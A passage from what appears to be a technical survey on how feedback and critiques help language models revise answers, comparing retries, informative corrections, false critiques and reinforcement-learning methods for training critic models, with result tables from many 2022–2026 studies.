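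The ranking changes when each student's result with its best teacher is compared with its own generic retry. On Omni-MATH, the best teacher added 27 points for Llama-8B but only 2 for GPT-OSS-120B. Weak students can evidently benefit a great deal from feedback, although the teacher may be solving much of the problem for them. On Codeforces, Llama-1B solved 1.8% of the problems by retrying and 21.3% with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher, but the teacher probably supplied much of the algorithm.

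An audit for leakage flagged at most 5% of teacher messages, but it covered only one student, excluded Codeforces, and looked only for messages that made the solution trivial. In the one conversation that Cupiał and colleagues print, the teacher's message gives the exact rotation for each of the four copies of a shape in an ARC-AGI puzzle, so the student still has to draw the grid but doesn't have to work out the rule.

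### Feedback from someone who knows what was wanted

Generic retries helped much less than corrections in an experiment on translating English into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested models on 500 requirements written by experts. After each translation, another model restated the formula in English, and a simulated user accepted it or sent a correction, for up to ten rounds.

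One requirement was that a projector's blackout blind must stay closed for the next five minutes. Qwen2.5-3B produced

F₍₀,₃₀₀₎ closed,

where F means "at some point" and the subscript gives the time window in seconds. The user replied that being closed at one instant was not enough. The model then changed F to G, which means "throughout", and the formula was right.

In the control condition, the user's correction became a statement that the formula was incorrect and a request to try again. The one-translation figures come from the main experiment, and the other two columns from the comparison of feedback:

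| Model | One translation | Generic retry | Informative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 17.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 50.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 88.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 89.9% | 99.5% |

Informative feedback beat the generic retry by 9.6 to 26.5 points, and the retry barely improved on a single translation. One likely reason is that 43 of the 500 requirements (8.6%) left out something essential, such as a threshold or time limit, which a model cannot reliably recover by trying again. Qwen3.8-Max failed on a similar share of requirements, 10.1%, with generic retries, though Ye and Yin do not report which ones it failed.

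The corrections also came close to giving the answer, since they restated in English what the formula should mean. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of learning what a user wants than for the value of diagnosing faulty reasoning. Even so, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% with an average of more than eight corrections per requirement. Qwen2.5-3B also struggled when a requirement had several parts. In one example with four constraints, it fixed the first by the fourth round and then repeated the same formula until the tenth, although the user kept restating the other three.

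Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, separated the news of failure from the explanation. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command, so that the command deleted every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote feedback at three levels of detail. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the answers, and a judge checked whether the revisions had fixed the planted error:

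| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a bare verdict provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction. For Qwen3-8B, almost half of the benefit came from the last step, which added an explanation of how to fix the error. These results are a best case for the critic, because the model that wrote the feedback had planted the error and so had its exact location. On the full set of 2,000 corrupted answers, full corrections raised the share fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.

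Real user feedback also helped. In 1,000 examples from people's conversations with models, the share of complaints that the revision resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. The judge was much less reliable on these examples. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

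Judging which revision was better overall would have hidden much of the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the problem with feedback but not without it, and used a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick the better revision. It picked the fixed one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and only 34% of those from real conversations. The revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced the choice. If such a judge set the reward in training, the policy could lose reward for using a critique correctly.

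### When starting afresh works better

In some experiments with small models, discarding the failed answer worked better than revising it. *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford student project, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model retried 800 failed attempts under each condition. It solved 6.9% with fresh resampling, 4.3% with a generic retry, and 4.8% with localized feedback, such as the value the expression produced and the target it missed. With localized feedback from a different failure, it solved 3.8%. It solved 2.5% with the longest feedback, which also gave the size of the error and told the model to search for a different expression.

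Two smaller repeats also favored resampling. Yao then trained the model on its successful second attempts, which raised first-attempt accuracy from 8.6% to 16.8% when those attempts were resamples and to 10.8% when they were repairs after localized feedback. But the project used one very small model and very few successes, and its feedback gave little help. Knowing that an expression is seven short of the target does not show which operation to change. The feedback conditions also showed the model its failed attempt, whereas resampling did not, so the harm could have come from either the text or the old attempt.

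Verma separated these effects with a placebo condition, in which the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, but no test output:

| Condition, within eight retries | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |

In the two smaller models, the harm came from showing the failed program, and real test output was not significantly better than the notice at any model size. Models that saw their old program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Verma calls this anchoring. Anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better, which may be why the harm almost disappeared in the largest model.

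İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, looked at harder cases, which small code models had failed to solve in all eight earlier samples. Resampling solved 26 of 290 such cases, while showing the model its failed program solved only 8. Adding facts from the failed tests brought the total back up to 26, but adding generic bullet points instead brought it only to 11. The facts therefore seem to have helped, but only enough to make up for the harm of showing the old program. Even this benefit is uncertain, because the generic bullet points did better than the facts in a small separate sample.

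Repair compares better with independent sampling in larger models. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested both on HumanEval. For Llama 3.1 8B, five independent samples beat repair from error messages by 79.9% to 76.8%. For Llama 3.3 70B, repair won by 93.3% to 90.9%, and for Qwen3 32B the two tied at 92.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the repair runs always took the most likely token, while the independent samples included more randomness.

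### Whether the text must match the error

Feedback can work better than resampling even when it does not diagnose the failure. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. When a program failed, a set of rules classified the failure and added a prepared instruction to the prompt, for example to grasp the object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one, and could retry up to five times.

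| Text in the prompt | Share of 252 failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (fresh resampling) | 68.3% |
| Instruction for the observed failure | 85.3% |
| Instruction for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed instruction per task | 86.1% |

The text added 17 points, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. The experiment could have missed an effect of about five points, and its 14 failure categories were coarse, so a more precise diagnosis might have helped. The instructions seem to have worked mainly as general advice about the task, which the model could have received before it failed. When Aphale and Singh put the fixed instruction in the first prompt, along with a slightly different request, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

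The content of the advice still mattered. In an earlier run, the share of failures recovered with generic instructions of the same length was 30 points lower than with resampling, so text with no useful content may not be a neutral control.

In 2024, Gehring and colleagues tested their trained programming models with a stronger form of shuffled feedback, replacing the real test output with output from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models repaired errors much less reliably, and their accuracy fell further behind the results with real feedback as the number of turns increased. But the chance that at least one of ten conversations would end in a correct program fell only slightly. The models seem to have kept producing different programs even when the feedback didn't show what to fix, so their success with real feedback came partly from using it and partly from varied attempts.

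### When the text matters

Feedback text is most useful when it gives the model something it could not easily find by trying again. On Linguini, where even the best student models often failed, Cupiał and colleagues gave Gemma 4 teachers the correct answer but told them not to reveal it. Students' accuracy within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. Giving the teacher the answer helped much less on Omni-MATH, where students could already solve many of the problems by retrying and teachers could find more of the errors without help. In 41% of the teacher comparisons on Omni-MATH, the model that was worse at solving the problems was the better teacher.

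A self-written critique adds no outside facts, so its value depends on whether the model can diagnose an error it has just made. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which introduced an early method for training models to revise harmful answers, compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written directly. According to a model trained to predict preferences, critiques made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers, so the request to revise seems to have been enough for that model.

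How much feedback helps depends on the model's strength and the task. The 0.5-billion-parameter models could barely use corrections, while GPT-OSS-120B gained little from feedback on Omni-MATH because retrying alone brought it close to what it could reach with the best teacher. But in temporal logic, even the strongest models needed feedback to learn what the user meant.

Training can also change whether a model benefits from feedback. Gehring and colleagues compared three independent answers with up to three answers in a conversation that included test output:

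| Model on CodeContests | Independent answers | Conversation with test output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before training | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better without feedback. After training, it did clearly better with feedback, and the larger model's small advantage from feedback had grown to almost ten points. Most of the other comparisons in this section used models with no special training in revision, so they may underestimate how much a model could gain from feedback after learning to use it.

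## What makes a critique useful, and what a wrong one does

Critiques of the same answer can differ in three ways: whether the verdict is right, whether the flaws they name are real, and whether the revision made from them is better. These measures often disagree. Here are four possible critiques of the faulty median function, which returns the upper middle value for lists of even length:

| Critique | Verdict | Named flaw | Revision |
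|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect. Lists of even length give the upper middle value. Average the two." | Right | Real | Passes |
| "Incorrect. The index is one too high. Subtract 1." | Right | False | Fails |
| "Incorrect. `sorted` scrambles the caller's list. Use `statistics.median`." | Right | False | Passes |
| "Correct, but `xs` is a poor name for the list." | Wrong | Real but trivial | Fails |

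The second critique does the most damage even though its verdict is right, because the revised function also fails on most lists of odd length. The third critique is wrong about `sorted`, which makes a new list without changing the caller's, but it recommends a library function that works.

### A right verdict with a wrong reason

The verdict is the easiest of the three to check, and an early benchmark, CriticBench, rated a critique as good if its verdict was right. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had people judge the quality of critiques from that benchmark:

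| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Rating these critiques by whether their verdicts are right misjudges 40.6% of them. Good critiques were slightly more common when the verdict was wrong (78%) than when it was right (68%). Critique-GRPO discards critiques whose verdict disagrees with the known solution, but a filter like that would have kept the 26% of these critiques that were poor despite a right verdict.

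Wrong verdicts often start with a wrong reason. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when strong models wrongly judged an agent's work against a list of requirements, they had either accepted partial evidence as full success or added requirements not on the list. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 seldom made the same mistakes, with an average overlap of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. If two of these models independently raise the same objection, it is therefore less likely to be made up.

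More accurate verdicts do not always make a better reward. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, using a judge model's judgments as the reward. When the judge GPT-OSS-20B gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, it became less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies did better in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scores produced fewer ties, so GRPO had more differences to learn from.

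They also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Putting the verdict first produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the weaker judge. They suggest that an inaccurate critique can sway the verdict that follows it.

### Real flaws and invented ones

A critic can miss a flaw or report one that isn't there. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to critique summaries and found that the critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. They also found evidence that models could detect flaws that they left out of their critiques.

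In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) also studied the opposite error, reporting bugs that don't exist. Their model, OpenAI's CriticGPT, caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

The same trade-off appears in AI reviews of scientific papers. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of reviewing 271 papers. One system searched for problems, a second repeated the search with about three times as much computation, and a third used the extra computation mainly to check each complaint against the paper before searching for more.

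| Method | Papers with a major flaw missed | Papers with an unsupported major complaint | Complaints per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| More search | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| Check, then search | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

Checking complaints halved the share of papers that received an unsupported major complaint, and the system did not miss more flaws. In a separate test with inserted flaws, the system that checked complaints found 95.8% of the flaws and raised false concerns on 3.3% of matching papers without the flaw. The system with more search found 96.7% and raised false concerns on 10.8%. Other language models judged which complaints had support, so these rates depend on their judgment.

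How often critics invent flaws also depends on the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics almost never made up objections to right answers on the ARC benchmark. They did on programming problems, where they traced correct code incorrectly and then defended their wrong results. Running the code would expose many of these mistakes.

Researchers can measure whether a critic has found the real flaw by planting one. The scoring rule in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) accepts a judge's explanation only if it identifies the planted error, not if it merely calls one answer better or names a different error. A judge therefore gets no credit for a lucky verdict, but it is also penalized for naming a genuine flaw instead of the planted one.

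### Scoring a critique by what it fixes

Two papers from 2023 suggested that models have more trouble diagnosing mistakes than correcting them. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al.) found that models often gained little from repairing their programs with their own feedback, once the comparison accounted for the extra attempts. Feedback from a stronger model or a human programmer led to more successful repairs. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (Tyen et al.) found that models were poor at locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once they knew where it was.

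If a critique is meant to improve an answer, the most direct way to test it is to check the revision. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, a model critiques a solution and then writes a corrected one, and the critique scores well if the correction is right. The 2,093 test items come from eight sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the models critiqued their own answers, only OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, improved, and some of the others became less accurate.

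A model that is good at solving problems can do well on this test by ignoring the old solution and writing a new one. Tang and colleagues adjusted the instructions and added a check to discourage this. Another option is to give every critic the same reviser. In *ToolRM* (2025), a small Qwen3 model wrote function calls, which are requests to outside software, and revised them after a critique. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher with a specially trained critic than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the same critic before its training.

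Even with a fixed reviser, the score depends on both the critique's quality and the reviser's ability to use it. A weak reviser can fail to fix an answer despite a sound critique, and a critique can score well by giving away the answer without diagnosing anything.

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, separate three properties that make a critique useful: accuracy, completeness and constructiveness. Trained people critiqued video captions that a model had written. A critique such as "the camera movement is wrong" might be accurate, but "the camera tilts up and does not zoom" also tells the model what to write. All three properties affected how well models performed after training on the critiques.

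### Errors that survive near-perfect feedback

Good critiques still leave many errors uncorrected. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with feedback after every wrong answer. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback with access to the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where available, a full solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The models were three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

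Explanations helped much more than verdicts. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than when the model was told only "the answer is wrong".

Jiang and colleagues compared the results with a target accuracy, the level a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. The target allows for mistakes in the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15% to 25% below it on AIME, or roughly five to seven questions, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA.

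Another model, o4-mini, classified why the two versions of Claude failed the questions they never solved on four of the test sets. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the test and the version, to the model not using clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. But this category includes failures where the model could not carry out the correction as well as those where it ignored it. On multiplication with unfamiliar, hexadecimal-style rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, and these failures look more like inability to apply the feedback than ignoring it.

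Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found no support for them:

- **Overconfidence.** The probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer did not predict whether it would later correct a multiplication problem.
- **Familiar topics.** Models were not consistently worse at accepting corrections about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages.
- **Long solutions.** The number of reasoning steps a problem required had little relation to resistance.
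- **Unusually stubborn questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

Repetition remains a plausible cause. On multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated one or two options that the feedback had already rejected. Adding randomness to later attempts barely helped. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any the model had already given helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

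The failed answer in the prompt may encourage this repetition. Verma's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message appeared in the conversation, every model became more likely to write the same call again. When the models always chose the most likely token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the old call, and the error message did too little to counter it.

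If the old answer gets in the way, editing it should work better than commenting on it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, had GPT-5-mini replace the faulty sentence in an answer and delete the later text that depended on it. The original model then continued from the corrected text. In a control condition, the model received the same edited text as a new message, with the old conversation still in view. The table gives accuracy after nine rounds:

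| Model and test | Critique as a message | Edited text as a message | Continuing from the edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard MATH problems | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hard MATH problems | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

On GPQA, most of the gain came from the edit, and GPT-5-mini may have supplied knowledge that the smaller models lacked. Continuing directly from the corrected text added another 1.6 to 8 points across the four comparisons.

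### The same criticism with more or less detail

The wording of a critique can matter even when its main point stays the same. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tested this on translations of parliamentary speeches among English, German, Spanish and Chinese. Seven open models translated sentences and critiqued one another's translations as well as their own. Another model then rewrote 29,400 of the critiques, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation but change the tone, format or amount of detail. The original translator revised its work after reading each version, and an automatic measure, xCOMET, rated the results:

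| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, before any revision | 83.46 |
| Revised after the original critique | 82.13 |
| Revised after a critique with little detail | 83.30 |
| Revised after a critique with much detail | 80.67 |
| Revised after a critique with labeled sections | 83.69 |
| Revised after a critique in one paragraph | 83.43 |
| Revised after a neutral critique | 83.50 |
| Revised after a positive critique | 81.78 |
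| Revised after a negative critique | 81.69 |

The first two scores are averages over a larger set of translations, so they are only a rough baseline for the others. The comparison between brief and detailed critiques is sounder. Brief critiques did better for every translator in every language direction, and also scored higher on a second automatic measure. Their advantage shrank from 2.6 points to 1.2 when the critics wrote brief or detailed feedback without a separate rewriting step.

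The results for tone and format are weaker. Labeled sections showed no advantage over the original critiques on the second measure, and the negative rewrites often made the criticism more severe. Rewriting itself also lowered scores. Even critiques that the model rewrote almost word for word led to scores 1.87 points lower than the originals did.

Most of these critiques made good translations worse. Asking the translator for a second version without feedback raised scores by 0.39 points on a smaller sample. Brief critiques may therefore have done better because they prompted fewer unnecessary changes, not because they explained the problem more clearly. When a critique has to explain a reasoning error, leaving out detail could remove the part the model needs. But even on reasoning tasks, Critique-GRPO gained nothing from making its critiques three times as long.

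### What a false critique costs

If a verifier wrongly rejects a right answer, a careful model can check its work and give the same answer again, using one retry, but many models are less careful. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model told that its answer was wrong abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. Telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points early in its training and by about 9 points at a later stage, compared with neutrally asking it to review its answer.

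A false explanation can do more damage than a false claim alone. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B on multiple-choice questions that it got right only some of the time. The model saw its own worked answer and was then told in a message that another participant preferred a different option. In some conditions, the message also included an argument for that option.

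| Message | Right answers lost when the message was false | Wrong answers corrected when it was true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| Names another option | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Names another option and argues for it | 20.5% | 71.4% |

With its own reasoning in view, the model resisted a bare false claim but gave up a fifth of its right answers when the claim came with an argument. Its responsiveness to arguments also let it correct far more of its wrong answers. The false arguments are a harsh test, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them to be as persuasive as possible. The bare message also named an option, so it gave the model more than a verdict.

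False messages did more harm when they sounded confident. On questions the model otherwise almost always got right, its error rate was 27 percentage points higher after an assertive false argument than after one that began with a hedged claim. A critic that admits uncertainty may therefore do less harm when it is wrong.

Other models are also vulnerable to false arguments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a wrong answer from another model, with or without a plausible explanation. Adding the explanation raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had chosen questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so the rates would be lower on ordinary questions.

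By contrast, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) attributes regressions to telling the model that it had been wrong, and reports none when GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 received a critique without that statement. But each rate came from only 20 right answers, so a true rate above 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. Those critiques also questioned the structure of the reasoning and did not argue for a wrong answer, which may explain the different result.

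### Training a policy to withstand criticism

To give a policy practice at defending right answers, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, send feedback after right and wrong answers alike. The feedback comes from fixed templates that oppose the answer, ask neutrally for a check or support the answer. The program picks one at random, so the tone does not reveal whether the answer is right. The reward depends on both the first answer and the revision:

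| First answer and revision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +1 |
| Right, then right | +0.6 |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 |
| Right, then wrong | −1 |

These rewards favor caution about changing an answer. Suppose the policy assigns probability p to its current answer being right and probability q to an alternative being right. Keeping the answer has an expected reward of 0.7p − 0.1, and switching has 1.1q − 0.9p − 0.1. Switching therefore has the higher expected reward only if q is more than about 1.45 times p. If the reward depended only on the final answer, q would only have to exceed p.

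The rewards could also encourage the policy to answer wrongly at first, since correcting a wrong answer gets a higher reward than keeping a right one. *ReCrit* reduces this risk by applying the update mainly to the revision. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which can also discourage the policy from keeping right answers. If a group has two corrections, one right answer kept and one wrong answer kept, its average reward is 0.625. The right answer's advantage is then 0.6 − 0.625 = −0.025, so training slightly discourages the policy from keeping it.

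The method still worked well on questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B as the researchers added parts of the method:

| Version | First answer | Corrections | Regressions | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for each kind of change | 45.9% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
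| Adjusted reward sizes | 46.1% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More weight on the revision | 46.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model chooses the final answer | 46.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer increased corrections and regressions about equally, so accuracy barely changed. The full reward scheme almost tripled corrections and cut regressions by more than a third. The last step raised accuracy further but almost tripled regressions. Because that step adds another model that reasons about the question and the candidate answers, the 53.0% in the row above is a better measure of what the policy learned.

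The templates contain no claims about the question. *ReCrit* therefore shows that a policy can learn not to give in to unsupported criticism, but it does not test whether the policy can resist a detailed false explanation, which was the more harmful kind of criticism in Ni's experiment.

### A noisy critic compared with a noisy verdict

Ni's figures give a rough idea of how unreliable a critic can be before its explanations do more harm than good. An argument raised corrections by 48.1 points when it was true and regressions by 18.6 points when it was false. If a share s of the critic's objections is false, adding arguments helps as long as

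48.1 × (1 − s) > 18.6 × s,

or s is below about 72%. The threshold would differ for other models and critics, and the calculation leaves out objections that reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason.

Even an accurate critic can reach that share when the policy is strong, because few of the answers are wrong. Suppose the critic objects to 95% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the policy's first answers are right 60% of the time, about 14% of the objections are false. That share rises to 49% when the policy is right 90% of the time, and to 77% when it is right 97% of the time. The same critic could therefore help early in training and do harm later, even if its error rates stay the same.

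A false explanation can also deprive GRPO of a training signal. If eight revisions all follow the same false explanation, they may make the same mistake and earn the same reward, and GRPO relies on differences in reward within the group. After a false "Incorrect" with no explanation, the revisions may go in different directions, and some may pass.

A verifier's reward at least does not reinforce those failed revisions, but a critic that also sets the reward may reinforce revisions that follow its false advice.

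## Training a critic to write better critiques

An untrained critic often rejects right answers or names the wrong flaw. Researchers improve it by scoring the critiques it writes and using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring ones more likely. During this training, the policy usually revises its answers but is not updated itself. The hard part is scoring the critiques, because no program can directly check whether one is good.

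### Rewarding the verdict or the revision

A critique usually ends by calling the answer right or wrong. Write y for the policy's answer, c for the critique, y′ for the revision, and R for the verifier's result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let v(c) be 1 if the critique calls the answer right and 0 if it calls it wrong. The critic can then earn either of these rewards:

verdict reward = 1 if v(c) = R(y), otherwise 0

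revision reward = R(y′)

In the median exercise, they can disagree in both directions:

| First answer | Critique | Revision | Verdict reward | Revision reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty function | "Incorrect. The index is one too high. Subtract 1." | Follows the advice and fails | 1 | 0 |
| The repaired function | "Incorrect. It fails on lists of odd length." | Ignores the advice and passes | 0 | 1 |

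In the first row, the verdict reward reinforces advice that makes the function worse. In the second, the revision reward reinforces a false alarm.

Rewarding the critic for correct verdicts improves its explanations only to the extent that better explanations lead to better verdicts. Rewarding it for successful revisions improves its judgement only to the extent that its mistakes make the policy's revisions worse. The critic can also earn the revision reward by giving away the answer, or when the policy would have fixed the error without help.

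A critic can judge answers accurately and still do little to improve them. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B to critique mathematics by having it imitate about 10,000 critiques from a stronger model, all with correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, its share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques only raised the accuracy of the policy, the model that writes and revises the answers, from 14.4% to 15.0%, compared with 14.5% for the untrained critic's. The trained critic often reached the correct verdict through faulty reasoning and gave vague advice. Its 80.6% may also be less impressive than it looks. Before revision, 85.6% of the policy's answers were wrong, so if the verdict test covered all of these answers, a critic that rejected every one would have scored 85.6%.

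### CTRL: letting tests on the revision reward the critic

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, used the revision reward to train a critic for programming. Their method, CTRL, starts from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 32 billion parameters, which also serves as the fixed policy. Training has two stages:

1. **Supervised start.** The critic writes critiques with the test results in view. Its instructions depend on those results: brief praise if the program passes, advice to start again if it fails completely, and the exact error and failed test if it fails in part. The critic then learns to write the same critiques without the test results.
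2. **Reinforcement learning.** The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the policy revises the program once after each. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compares the critiques with one another.

Xie and colleagues also tried PPO, but its value network gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was, and training became unstable.

The table gives results for one revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all problems. Before revision, the policy's programs passed on 7.88%.

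| Feedback | Corrections | Regressions | Passed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test output | 2.42% | 1.33% | 8.97% |
| Untrained critic | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| Untrained critic with test results | 3.88% | 0.00% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| CTRL, supervised start only | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| CTRL, both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

The fully trained critic, which never sees test results, helped as much as an untrained critic that does see them. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs. The critic's feedback broke 38% of them after the supervised stage, but only 11% after reinforcement learning. CTRL's lead over GPT-4o also comes entirely from breaking fewer correct programs, since GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more corrections.

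This seems to be because the critic learned to give advice that does less harm when its verdict is wrong, rather than because its verdicts became more accurate. Its macro F1 score, which combines accuracy on right and wrong programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the supervised stage but only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

Avoiding damage matters more over several rounds. Suppose each revision mends a wrong answer with probability b and spoils a right one with probability g. If these stay constant, accuracy eventually settles at

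b / (b + g).

Halving the chance of damage therefore raises the long-run pass rate as much as doubling the chance of repair. In a simulation, Xie and colleagues gave a strong critic a repair chance of b = 0.3 and a damage chance of g = 0.1, which leads to a long-run pass rate of 75%. A weak critic, with b = 0.15 and g = 0.3, leads to 33%. In the experiment, five rounds with the CTRL critic raised the pass rate to 16.24%, with regressions still at 0.85%, while five rounds with GPT-4o as critic reached 12.48%.

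The gains were small on easier programming problems. One revision raised the pass rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.8% on MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with 10.5% of the first programs.

### Critics that object too little or too much

The revision reward does not always produce a careful critic. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three versions of it on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with Qwen2.5-3B as both critic and policy:

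| First answer and revision | Revision only | Change in correctness | Extra credit for corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative, protecting right answers but doing little to fix wrong ones. With extra credit for corrections, it became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but putting more right ones at risk. In all three runs, the critic got better at recognizing one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognizing the other.

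This can happen, for example, when a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The policy in these experiments got 66% of GSM8K right at first. Suppose that when the critic objects, the policy fixes 30% of wrong answers and keeps 50% of right ones, and that when the critic approves, the policy leaves its answer unchanged.

| Critic's habit | Average reward, revision only | Average reward, extra credit for corrections |
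|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Objects to every answer | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The first reward favors blanket approval and the second favors blanket objection. Neither habit requires the critic to judge anything.

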